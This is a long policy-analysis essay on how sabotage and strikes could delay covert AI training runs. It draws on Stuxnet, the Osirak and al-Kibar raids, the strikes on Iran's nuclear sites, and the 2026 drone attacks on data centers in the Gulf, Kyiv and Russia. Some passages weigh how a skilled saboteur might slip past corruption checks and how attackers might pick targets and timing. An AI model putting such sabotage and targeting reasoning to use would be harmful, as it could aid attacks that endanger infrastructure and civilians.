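Developers have become much better at catching faulty computation. On Google's earlier large runs, finding the responsible machine could take many hours, and the team then had to redo many possibly corrupted steps. For the run that *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes, the system immediately repeated any suspicious step and compared the results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats were due to real hardware corruption, or about one step in every 6,700. The other repeats were false alarms, but they added very little work.

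This check works only if a healthy machine gives exactly the same answer every time. Many training systems used to give slightly different answers from run to run, but some no longer do. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Meituan made every step of its training exactly repeatable and searched for corruption when the chips would otherwise have been idle.

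Repairs can also be quick. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested a simple detector on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. When it flagged a harmful update, recomputing the latest step undid most of the damage.

Silent corruption is still an unsolved problem, however. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) calls it "critical yet often overlooked" and reports that the company's own checks add significant overhead. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes it as still a critical challenge. The published figures also exclude corruption that nobody detected.

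A larger reservation is that engineers built these checks to find accidents. Chips fail more or less at random, so repeating a calculation usually gives a different answer. But Fast16 spread across the victims' network, so a second computer gave the same false answer as the first. The record on silent corruption is therefore evidence that clumsy interference would probably be found quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about a skilled attacker who has studied the project's defenses.

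### How much time sabotage could cost

Once developers find the interference, they can return to a checkpoint from before it began. If the chips are undamaged, the first section's formula for delay reduces to *a* + *L*, where *a* is now the days needed to find and remove the interference and *L* is the days of work since the last sound checkpoint.

Suppose sabotage begins on day 50 of a 100-day run. If the developers notice on day 80 and need five days to clean up, they lose 35 days. If they notice after one day, they lose only six. To delay a project by several weeks, the sabotage must usually stay hidden for several weeks and do enough harm throughout to make the work done in that time worthless.

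Natanz was more vulnerable in this respect because damage to its centrifuges was permanent. An attacker could instead try to wear out a project's chips, and *Superintelligence Strategy* includes attacks that make chips fail more often. But if a project lost about 11.5% of its chips, the same share as Iran lost of its centrifuges, and replaced none of them, 70 days of remaining work would take about 79. A nine-day delay would rarely justify the risk of such an operation.

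The saboteur gains most if the developers never find the interference, because they might then abandon the model or retrain it from the start and lose the whole 100 days. The saboteur cannot count on this outcome.

### Getting in before the run ends

Stuxnet's makers could be patient because Natanz was going to operate for many years. Meituan finished a whole training run within 30 days, about as long as Stuxnet spent recording normal readings. Even the nine-month runs that Epoch AI expects by around 2027 would be much shorter than the two years between the first preparations for Stuxnet and its installation.

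A state could respond in time if it already had access to the developers' network when it discovered the run. Zetter explains that spies and saboteurs break into networks in much the same way, and that an intruder who came to steal information can later switch to causing damage. A government that learned of a covert run by reading the developers' messages might therefore be nearly ready to sabotage it, whereas one that learned of it from a satellite photograph of a cooling plant would first have to gain access, probably to a site with no internet connection and a carefully chosen staff.

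Access also has to be maintained as the target's software changes. Fast16's makers supported eight to ten versions of one simulation program, apparently adding each version as the engineers switched to it. AI developers rewrite their training software constantly, so an attack prepared for last year's run might not work on this year's.

*Against racing to AGI* predicts that the lax security Hendrycks and Khoja describe will improve as governments take more interest in the projects. Developers could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software, and use AI to monitor staff and networks more closely. The paper adds that very few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. A covert government project would probably be among the better defended projects from the start.

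A sabotage method usually stops being useful once it is discovered. After 2010, security companies published analyses of Stuxnet, and specialists who had ignored industrial control systems began to search them for flaws. But discovery can also add to the delay. Iran shut down many of its cascades for months, which probably limited further damage but also kept those centrifuges from enriching uranium. Zero Day adds that Iranian engineers stopped trusting their equipment and had reason to suspect that every glitch was sabotage. An AI developer that found an intruder might likewise halt the run to inspect everything, and lose more time to the search than to the original damage.

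### Secrecy and deterrence

Secrecy has clear advantages for an attacker. Developers who blame a faulty chip will not look for an intruder, and their government has nobody to retaliate against. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that some cyberattacks leave few signs and so cause little diplomatic trouble. But an attack that nobody notices does not show other states that the attacker is ready to attack a dangerous project, and the paper says each side's readiness to do so "must be common knowledge" if deterrence is to hold.

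An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that cyberattacks are a poor tool of coercion because a state gives in to pressure only if it knows who is applying it and what they want, and a cyberattack often leaves both unclear.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who the saboteur is, but the developer does need to know that sabotage happens. In the earlier calculation of whether racing is worthwhile, a developer's decision depends on its own estimate of *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds. If sabotage ruins a run and the developer blames bad luck, its estimate doesn't change and it tries again. The saboteur has gained some time but deterred nobody. Sabotage deters only if the developer eventually learns of it, and the saboteur will then probably be unable to use the same method again.

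Iran learned of the sabotage and continued its nuclear program. Its leaders may have thought the damage too small to worry about, and the attackers had meant to slow the program in secret rather than to send a warning. Even so, Stuxnet, the most famous case of covert sabotage, offers little evidence that fear of further sabotage will stop a determined government.

A state could try to deter projects while keeping its sabotage deniable by announcing which projects it will not tolerate and then denying each attack. The developer would understand the message without proof of who sent it. But the announcement would also make that state the first suspect whenever a run went wrong. Silent data corruption occurs every week or two in a large run, so a nervous government could easily mistake a faulty chip for an attack.

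## Air strikes on nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Analysts still disagree about how much damage Stuxnet did. The damage from bombing is usually clearer, but how long it delays a nuclear program can be just as uncertain. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026. Each attack wrecked its main targets. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but Iran may have lost as little as six months, and scholars still dispute whether the 1981 raid delayed an Iraqi bomb at all.

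### The raid on Osirak

Iraq's Osirak reactor was never secret. France agreed in 1975 to supply it, and that September Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic bomb. A working reactor slowly turns uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb just as highly enriched uranium can. But Iraq had accepted close supervision. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would visit regularly, French technicians would work at the site, and France could cut off the fuel if Iraq misused it.

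The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes how Israel first tried to stop Iraq's reactor project by other means. Israel asked France to cancel the sale and leaked warnings to the press. Explosions in April 1979 hit the French warehouse where the reactor core awaited shipment, and assassins killed three scientists working on it. None of this stopped the project, and in October 1980 Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued for an air strike in his security cabinet, where the head of military intelligence and others questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb. Begin wanted to attack before the reactor started up, because bombing it later might release radioactive material. On June 7, 1981, eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes.

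Iraq kept its scientists and about 12 kilograms of highly enriched reactor fuel that France had already delivered. The fuel stayed under IAEA supervision, and Iraq tried but failed to use it for a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War.

### Whether the raid delayed Iraq

The UN Security Council condemned the raid, but many people later regarded it as a success. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, thought the raid had set Iraq back only just enough that it had no bomb when the Gulf War began, and that the sanctions and inspections after the war kept it from ever getting one.

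In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the Osirak reactor would probably never have produced a bomb. Even a sophisticated design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of how much Osirak could make in a year varied widely. The last column below divides 5 kilograms by each estimate.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
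|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more skeptical, and thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead. The CIA said Iraq could raise its output to 10 kilograms a year by surrounding the reactor core with extra uranium, but strongly doubted that it could do so unnoticed. Reiter also doubts it, because making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, in front of French technicians and cameras, and would have used suspicious amounts of French fuel.

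Reiter also argues that the raid may have sped up Iraq's weapons program. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist who had been in prison, and told him to build a weapon in secret. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins, while Jafar's staff worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Albright, the former inspector whose institute studied the damage at Natanz, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

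Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. On this view, the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which raised technical problems it could not solve in time. Reiter replies that Iraq hadn't solved the problems of weapon design either, and that these would have delayed it whichever material it used.

*Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 history based on new Iraqi sources, argues that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb a decade later. Richard Betts of Columbia University, quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), sees no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's program at all.

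Barak's figure is hard to believe. If Iraq was on course for a bomb around 1995 and the raid had delayed it by 15 years, Iraq would otherwise have had one in 1980, before the reactor had started. But the claim that the raid caused the secret program also needs some caution. By Reiter's own account, the Iranian revolution had already made Iraq keener on a bomb, and in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one. The program might have grown without the raid, though probably later. The timing and secrecy of the expansion, and what Saddam told Jafar, are good evidence that the raid mattered, but they don't show how large the program would have become without it.

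Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor argue, as The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* does, that even a temporary halt gives other events a chance to intervene. In Iraq's case, Israel could not have planned on the events that followed. Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the resulting war. Coalition bombing missed large parts of the enrichment program because the attackers did not know about them, and inspectors on the ground had to find and destroy what remained.

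### Al-Kibar and the value of silence

Syria hid its reactor far better. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), construction at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, began in 2001 and was nearly complete in 2007. CIA director Michael Hayden said in a speech, reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), that American intelligence knew Syria and North Korea had been cooperating since the late 1990s. Clear evidence of a reactor came only in March 2007, when Israeli agents searched the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission and found about three dozen photographs taken inside the building.

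The following month, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service briefed the American national security adviser, according to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*. The US government had the photographs but still felt that the evidence did not justify a preemptive strike, Ynet's *IAF dropped 17 tons of explosives on Syria reactor in '07* reports. Israel attacked alone on September 6, about six months after the search in Vienna.

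Israel had boasted about the Osirak strike before its pilots were home, but it said nothing about bombing Syria's reactor. Ynet explains that Syria had broken its commitments to the IAEA by not declaring the reactor, so Israeli officials expected President Bashar al-Assad to prefer keeping the strike quiet, as long as nobody humiliated him in public. *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria* (Yadlin and Siman-Tov, 2018) lists predicting Assad's reaction among the main tasks of Israeli intelligence, alongside finding the reactor. The prediction was right. Syria did not retaliate, and it covered up what remained at the site.

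The IAEA did not conclude until May 2011, years after the raid, that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists as evidence the building's size, its water pumps, nuclear material in samples from the site, and contradictions in Syria's story. A government that had waited for this standard of proof before striking would have faced a working reactor for years.

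Al-Kibar is the clearest success of the three cases. The Arms Control Association attributes this to Syria lacking the scientific capacity to rebuild a reactor that North Korea had engineered. The civil war that began in 2011 also made a second attempt very unlikely, so the raid was not the only reason Syria didn't rebuild.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran's enrichment program was much larger than either of these, and until June 2025 inspectors visited its main plants. On June 12 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on June 13, but Israel began bombing that day and the inspectors never got in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

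The United States joined the attack on June 22, hitting Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with aircraft and missiles. Together the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. As far as anyone knows, they did not destroy Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, just short of weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that this would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

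Estimates of the setback to Iran's nuclear program differed from the start. American officials said about two years, while a leaked report from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months. *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Reuters report published by Ynet, gives a later and better documented estimate, based on three sources who described US intelligence assessments. Before the strikes, the agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterward they thought it would need about nine months to a year, roughly six months longer.

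The war that began on February 28, 2026 did not change the agencies' estimate, which in May, after two months of fighting, was still nine months to a year. American attacks had concentrated on Iran's conventional forces and leaders, and the remaining nuclear material was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. White House officials said that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear facilities, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Iran could no longer protect a rush to build a bomb because its air defenses were in ruins. Albright suggested that the killing of leading scientists had also set Iran back by destroying know-how, a loss the estimates might miss.

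These figures give the time Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to, which does not shrink while Iran does nothing. They are therefore different from the delay in the first section's formula. If Iran had been about to start in June 2025, it could have had a bomb between September and December of that year. If it had been about to start in May 2026, the earliest dates were February to May 2027, about 17 months later. But if Iran had no plan to build a bomb, the strikes did not delay one and only lengthened the warning its enemies would get. US agencies and the IAEA think Iran stopped designing a warhead in 2003, so this second case may be closer to the truth.

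Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Albright's institute thinks 265 to 287 kilograms of the uranium may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders the size of scuba tanks, and US agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. American officials considered sending ground troops to seize it.

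Iran responded to the first strikes with missiles against an American air base in Qatar. In 2026 it severely restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and attacked targets across the Gulf, including data centers. It also shut out IAEA inspectors. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that in the quarter before the agency's November meeting, the only inspections in the country were at an undamaged power station.

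Iran has meanwhile moved nuclear work underground. In *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*, Ben-Yishai (2026) writes that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges going into the deeply buried site since the fall of 2025. An attack there would need proof of nuclear activity and fresh stocks of American bunker-busting bombs. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Bermudez (2026) found more construction at the mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time.

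By June 2026, Western officials rated the risk of a secret Iranian bomb effort higher than before the first strikes, according to a secondhand report, The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that US intelligence judged in July that continued attacks were unlikely to soften Iran's position. These judgments about intentions are harder to check than physical damage, but they resemble what happened in Iraq after 1981. As of early December, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and talks had stalled despite a memorandum they signed in June, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

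### Uranium, checkpoints and know-how

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% resembles a checkpoint that survives the loss of a cluster. Enrichment takes the most work at the low levels, so nearly all the work needed to reach weapons-grade is already done. Iran needs centrifuges to finish enriching the uranium, just as a developer needs chips to finish training a model from a checkpoint. If Iran still has enough centrifuges, or can build them, it can resume enrichment from 60%.

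A checkpoint is much harder to destroy or monitor than Iran's uranium. Iran can move its one stock of uranium but not duplicate it, and satellites can look for trucks at the tunnel entrances. A project can copy a checkpoint to another city every day without anyone outside seeing it. Two air forces could not eliminate 440 kilograms of uranium at sites they had studied for years, so an attacker should not count on eliminating every copy of a checkpoint.

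The scientists' knowledge corresponds to the algorithms and engineering skill behind a model. The strike on Al-Kibar suggests that strikes work best against a country that got what it lost from abroad and can't replace it. Many AI developers know how to train a large model, so a covert project will rarely lack knowledge. It may lack chips, because few countries can make advanced ones. If a state lost its only cluster, which it had smuggled in, and its suppliers were then cut off, it could be in a position similar to Syria's even if all its engineers and checkpoints survived.

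### When a strike speeds up the program

Osirak also shows that a government may put far more into a program after an attack than before it. In the formula for delay, this means a replacement speed *s* above 1. In the first section's example, a strike on day 40 of a 100-day run caused a 92-day delay when a day-old checkpoint survived, because the project waited 30 days for a cluster half as fast. If the government instead supplied twice the original computing power after the same wait, the delay would be half a day. With three times the original computing power, the project would finish almost ten days ahead of the original schedule.

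How likely a strike is to speed up the program it targets depends on how hard the state was already trying. Iraq's nuclear program lacked direction in 1981 and had plenty of room to grow. A covert training run that already has every chip its government can hide has very little room to grow, and no state can build a large new cluster in 30 days. The risk is greater if the target is a company or a small government project in a country with many more chips in ordinary use. Even then, the strike is more likely to speed up work on the next model than on the interrupted one.

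After the bombing, Iraq and Iran both moved nuclear work out of inspectors' sight, so their enemies knew less about the programs when deciding whether to strike again. If an AI agreement relied on inspections to find covert training runs, a strike on the first one found could end inspectors' access to every other data center in the country.

### Months to decide

In all three cases, the attackers had more time than a 100-day training run would give them. Israel knew about Osirak for more than five years before bombing it. Iran's plant at Natanz had been public knowledge for over two decades when it was bombed. The evidence on al-Kibar came late, but Israel still took about six months to strike after obtaining the photographs, although its government was willing, its air force was practiced and the target was a single undefended building.

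A response that took six months would come about 80 days after a 100-day run had ended, even if the attacker detected the run on its first day. It would come before a nine-month run ended only if the attacker detected the run within the first three months. Israel chose some of the delay in 2007, since a reactor under construction is no immediate danger, and it might have moved faster if it had had less time. But it spent much of the delay on questions that would also arise with a data center: whether the evidence was good enough, whether an ally would act first, and how the target country would respond.

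Israel could also estimate its deadline for striking each reactor, because it wanted to attack before the reactor started and could follow the construction. A data center, by contrast, looks the same from outside throughout a training run. Unless a spy or an intercepted message reveals how far the training has got, the attacker will not know whether it has months left or the run has already finished.

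## The attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine in 2026

In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine carried out the first wartime attacks on large commercial data centers. None of them was trying to stop a training run, but fire, water and power cuts do the same damage whatever the computers are working on. The attacks therefore give some idea of how an attack would affect a training run, and they are better evidence than the bombing of reactors.

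### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit a data center in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes the company's first notices, which mentioned only "objects" that had struck the building and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power and the backup generators while it fought the fire. AWS first expected to restore connections within several hours, then changed its estimate to at least a day because it had to repair the building and its cooling and power systems. About 60 of its services in the region were down.

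AWS later confirmed that drones had hit two of its data centers in the UAE, and that another drone had come down close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. According to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain* (2026), businesses, financial institutions and government bodies depended on the affected services.

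At first the disruption looked limited. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), AWS prepares for the loss of a building by grouping its data centers into 39 regions around the world. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are some distance apart but within 100 kilometers of each other. If one data center fails, others in the same zone normally take over its work. If several in one zone fail together, the rest may not have enough capacity.

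The damage was much worse than the first notices suggested. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that a second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region, where the damage had exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand. It had also lost the data held only in one of the three UAE zones, the one AWS had expected on the first day to reconnect within hours. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

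Most customers had recovered long before that. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes an AWS statement that most had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS had advised them to do this in the first days after the strikes, ideally in Europe.

By September 15, the first zone had been out of action for 198 days, almost long enough for two consecutive 100-day training runs. But a developer training a model there could have resumed from a checkpoint as soon as it found enough chips elsewhere, perhaps long before AWS repaired the building. AWS also had little reason to hurry repairs to a site within range of Iranian drones once most of its customers had left.

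The strikes illustrate why a developer should keep copies of its checkpoints in more than one region. A checkpoint stored only in Bahrain would have been lost, even with copies in several zones there, while a copy in Europe would have survived. An ordinary company can easily send copies abroad, but a covert project has to weigh the protection against the risk that a spy will notice the transfer or find the second site. If it keeps everything in one place for secrecy, it could lose the whole run in one strike.

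### Russian strikes on Kyiv

In late September, Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centers and internet providers. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that an attack on September 23 damaged the equipment of two providers and disrupted internet service for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Two days later, a drone hit a Kyiv business center that housed a data center of the telecommunications company Datagroup. The attack killed four people and injured seven. Datagroup's services kept running from backup sites, and the company said its customers' data was safe.

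Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that a strike the following day forced another Ukrainian company, Cosmonova, to shut down its Kyiv data center, and several television channels went off the air. On September 27, Russian forces struck a data center in Kyiv twice and injured three people, two of them children, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026). *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a strike on a third company's data center in Kyiv on the night before September 30.

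Datagroup and Cosmonova both lost a data center in an office building, but only Cosmonova's customers lost their service. Part of the difference may be luck, since nobody has published a close comparison of the damage, but Datagroup also had other sites ready to take over. A developer with a spare cluster and a recent checkpoint would recover from a strike in much the same way.

Russia's Defense Ministry said the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces, a claim that bears on whether the strikes were lawful. Ukrainian officials reported no sign of damage to military or state communications, but civilians lost important services. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said the strikes had disrupted access to air raid warnings on mobile phones. If the data centers did handle intelligence, that work probably moved to other machines as easily as Datagroup's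 customers did.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine responded in October by attacking Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex runs a search engine, a taxi service, food delivery and a cloud business, and trains its own language models. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) gives the dates of the strikes and the locations of the company's three supercomputers. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the state of each site after the attack. A fourth strike hit a data center in Balakovo that was being built by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI.

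| Date | Site | Supercomputers | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of October 7–8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov | Fire; all operations halted |
| Night of October 8–9 | Yandex, Kaluga | None | Part of the site disabled |
| Night of October 10–11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Galushkin | Whole site offline |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | One planned for 2027 | Damage to the unfinished building |

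Kaluga is Yandex's largest data center. UNITED24 Media's *Yandex Takes a Second Data Center Hit in 48 Hours* says it has 3,800 server racks and that the attack disabled several of its modules. The rest of the site kept working. A training run might also continue more slowly after a partial hit. If a cluster lost a third of its chips with 60 days of training left, and the developers could restart at once from a day-old checkpoint, the remaining work would take about 91 days, a delay of roughly a month. The delay would be longer if the strike also cut the power or the network that links the chips.

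The attacks on Yandex disrupted daily life across Russia. People had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Hyatt (2026), in *'We always respond in kind'*, reports outages at several banking services, at the video site RuTube and on the Russian Railways website after the first strike alone. Yandex's cloud business advised customers to move some of their services elsewhere.

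This harm was hard to avoid because two of the three Yandex sites housed everyday services as well as supercomputers. A state could similarly hide a training run in one hall of a data center that also serves banks and hospitals. Even an attacker who knew which building held the run might be unable to strike it without cutting off the building's other users.

The Balakovo data center had no such users, since Sberbank did not expect to finish it until early 2027. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) says the center was to hold about 120,000 servers. Photographs suggest the strike damaged the building and a nearby hangar. The drone attack also damaged homes in the city and killed one person.

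Sberbank's services continued as normal after the attack. *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report on KSL, notes that some Russian commentators took this as proof that Sberbank protected its data centers better than Yandex did. A simpler explanation is that the building was unfinished and ran few services.

Attacking a data center before it opens has some of the same appeal as bombing the Osirak reactor before it started up. An early strike interrupts no civilian services and delays every training run planned for the site. But it may come before the owner has installed the chips, which can be much harder to replace than the building. It also does not stop a covert run already under way elsewhere.

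### Whether the supercomputers survived

In the week after the strikes, it looked as if Yandex had lost all three supercomputers. Meduza quotes four computing specialists who were convinced that the company's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, so soot from the fires could have reached electronics that the flames did not. According to the article, cleaning the machines could take months and replacing ruined chips could take years.

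On October 26, Yandex announced that the strikes had not damaged any of the three supercomputers. It said it had moved them to more secure locations and would keep using them to train language models, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). They were not yet running again, 18 days after the attack on Sasovo.

Neither account is strong evidence. The specialists were reasoning mainly from the design of the cooling system, and Yandex had customers and investors to reassure. But Yandex knows the condition of its own machines and would look foolish if they never returned to service. Training a new model on them in the coming months would largely settle the question.

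How long a developer is delayed depends heavily on which account was right. Suppose the developer has a day-old checkpoint, and the original chips survive but take 30 days to move. The chips are as fast as before, so the delay is 31 days whenever the strike comes, compared with 52 days or more for the half-speed replacements in the first section's example. If smoke has ruined the chips and equally fast ones take two years to arrive, the delay is just over two years.

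From outside, the attacker could see the same burned roof in both cases. It would have to guess whether it had gained a month or two years, and decide whether to strike again. Early reports would not help much. Amazon's first notices were far too optimistic, and the first assessments of the damage to Yandex may have been far too pessimistic.

Yandex could move its machines partly because they were fairly small and did not depend on one another. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a source close to the company who described them as three independent nodes, which can stand in different places. The owner of a 200,000-chip cluster would find this harder, because few other buildings would have enough electricity and cooling. The evacuation is therefore poor evidence about the largest training runs, but it is more relevant to covert ones, since a cluster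 small enough to hide may also be small enough to move.

### Replacing lost chips

The three supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020. Chervonenkis, the most powerful of them, was the world's 19th fastest supercomputer in 2021 and had fallen to 101st by the time of the strikes. Western sanctions make even chips this old difficult for Russia to replace. On September 29, a week before the first strike, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said the difficulty of buying chips was the biggest reason Russia lagged behind the United States and China in AI.

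Some chips still get through. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian IT expert, told Reuters that importers find a seller who isn't afraid of sanctions, then bring the chips in at a high price and by indirect routes. Sberbank is also negotiating with Chinese chipmakers, but Alexander Vedyakhin, its first deputy chief executive, considers Nvidia's hold on the industry's standard software an even bigger problem than the supply of chips. A project that switched to another make of chip mid-run would probably have to adapt its training software before it could resume, which would prolong the delay even after the new chips arrived.

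Amazon, at the other extreme, plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so the chips it lost in the Gulf were a small part of what it owned. A covert project could be in either position, depending on whose chips it can use.

The strikes' effect on Russian AI is hard to judge because estimates of Russia's earlier position differ so widely. Sberbank put Russian models up to nine months behind the leaders, while a Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations put Russia three to five years behind. The Council expects the strikes to hold Russia back further but to have very little effect on the global AI race. *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, November 2026) said the strikes added to existing shortages of chips and electricity.

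### Retaliation and new threats

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described the first Yandex strike as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters on October 8, adding that Russia was still striking Ukrainian data centers. On December 2, Russia's Defense Ministry reported another night of attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure, and a data center was among the targets, according to Lenta.ru's *Удары России по Украине 2 декабря* (2026).

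The exchange is weak evidence about whether threats to data centers can deter. The two countries had already attacked each other's refineries, power stations and ports, so the threat of losing some data centers added little to the damage each side already faced. The United States and China have far more to lose from a first strike of this kind, which might make the threat more effective but more dangerous to carry out.

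Iran chose targets in countries that were not attacking it, though both the UAE and Bahrain host American bases. Its Revolutionary Guard said it struck Amazon's data centers because the company supported the American military. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. It has also threatened Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus whose plans are now under review. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

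A government that attacked a rival's training run would therefore have to consider retaliation against data centers abroad as well as at home. Its companies may own many abroad that are easier for the rival to reach and less well defended. AWS protects its sites with guards, fences and cameras, which are meant to keep out intruders and are useless against drones.

Russia's digital ministry is discussing with the military how to protect data centers, and a decree President Vladimir Putin issued in August lets the state take over the running of poorly protected facilities. Some Ukrainian companies have responded by moving data abroad. Russian companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

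If AI developers did the same, a second strike would be much harder to justify. Ukraine can attack a data center in Kaluga as part of its current war with Russia, but attacking a Russian company's servers in Kazakhstan would mean bombing a country it is at peace with.

### How quickly the attackers acted

Iran hit the first Amazon data center about a day after the war began. Ukraine struck Yandex about two weeks after the late-September attacks on Kyiv's internet providers and data centers. Israel, by comparison, took about six months to strike al-Kibar. If a state could respond to a covert training run as fast as Iran or Ukraine did, it would have time to stop most runs it detected.

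But Iran and Ukraine could skip the slowest steps. They were already at war, so they did not have to decide whether to start one. The data centers were well known and hard to hide, and any large one would serve as a target, so the attackers did not need to find out what the computers inside were doing. A state at peace that suspected a covert run would have to decide whether to start a war, find the data center, and establish what it was being used for.

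The Gulf strikes are also weak evidence of how hard it would be to hit one chosen building. According to the UAE's armed forces, Iran attacked the country with 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones in the opening days of the war, and these hit two data centers among many other sites. A peacetime attacker could not hide a strike in a barrage of that size. Ukraine's record is more impressive, because it hit four chosen sites within a week in Russia, which had been defending itself against drones for more than four years. But none of them was a leading AI developer's main cluster, which a worried government might defend much more heavily.

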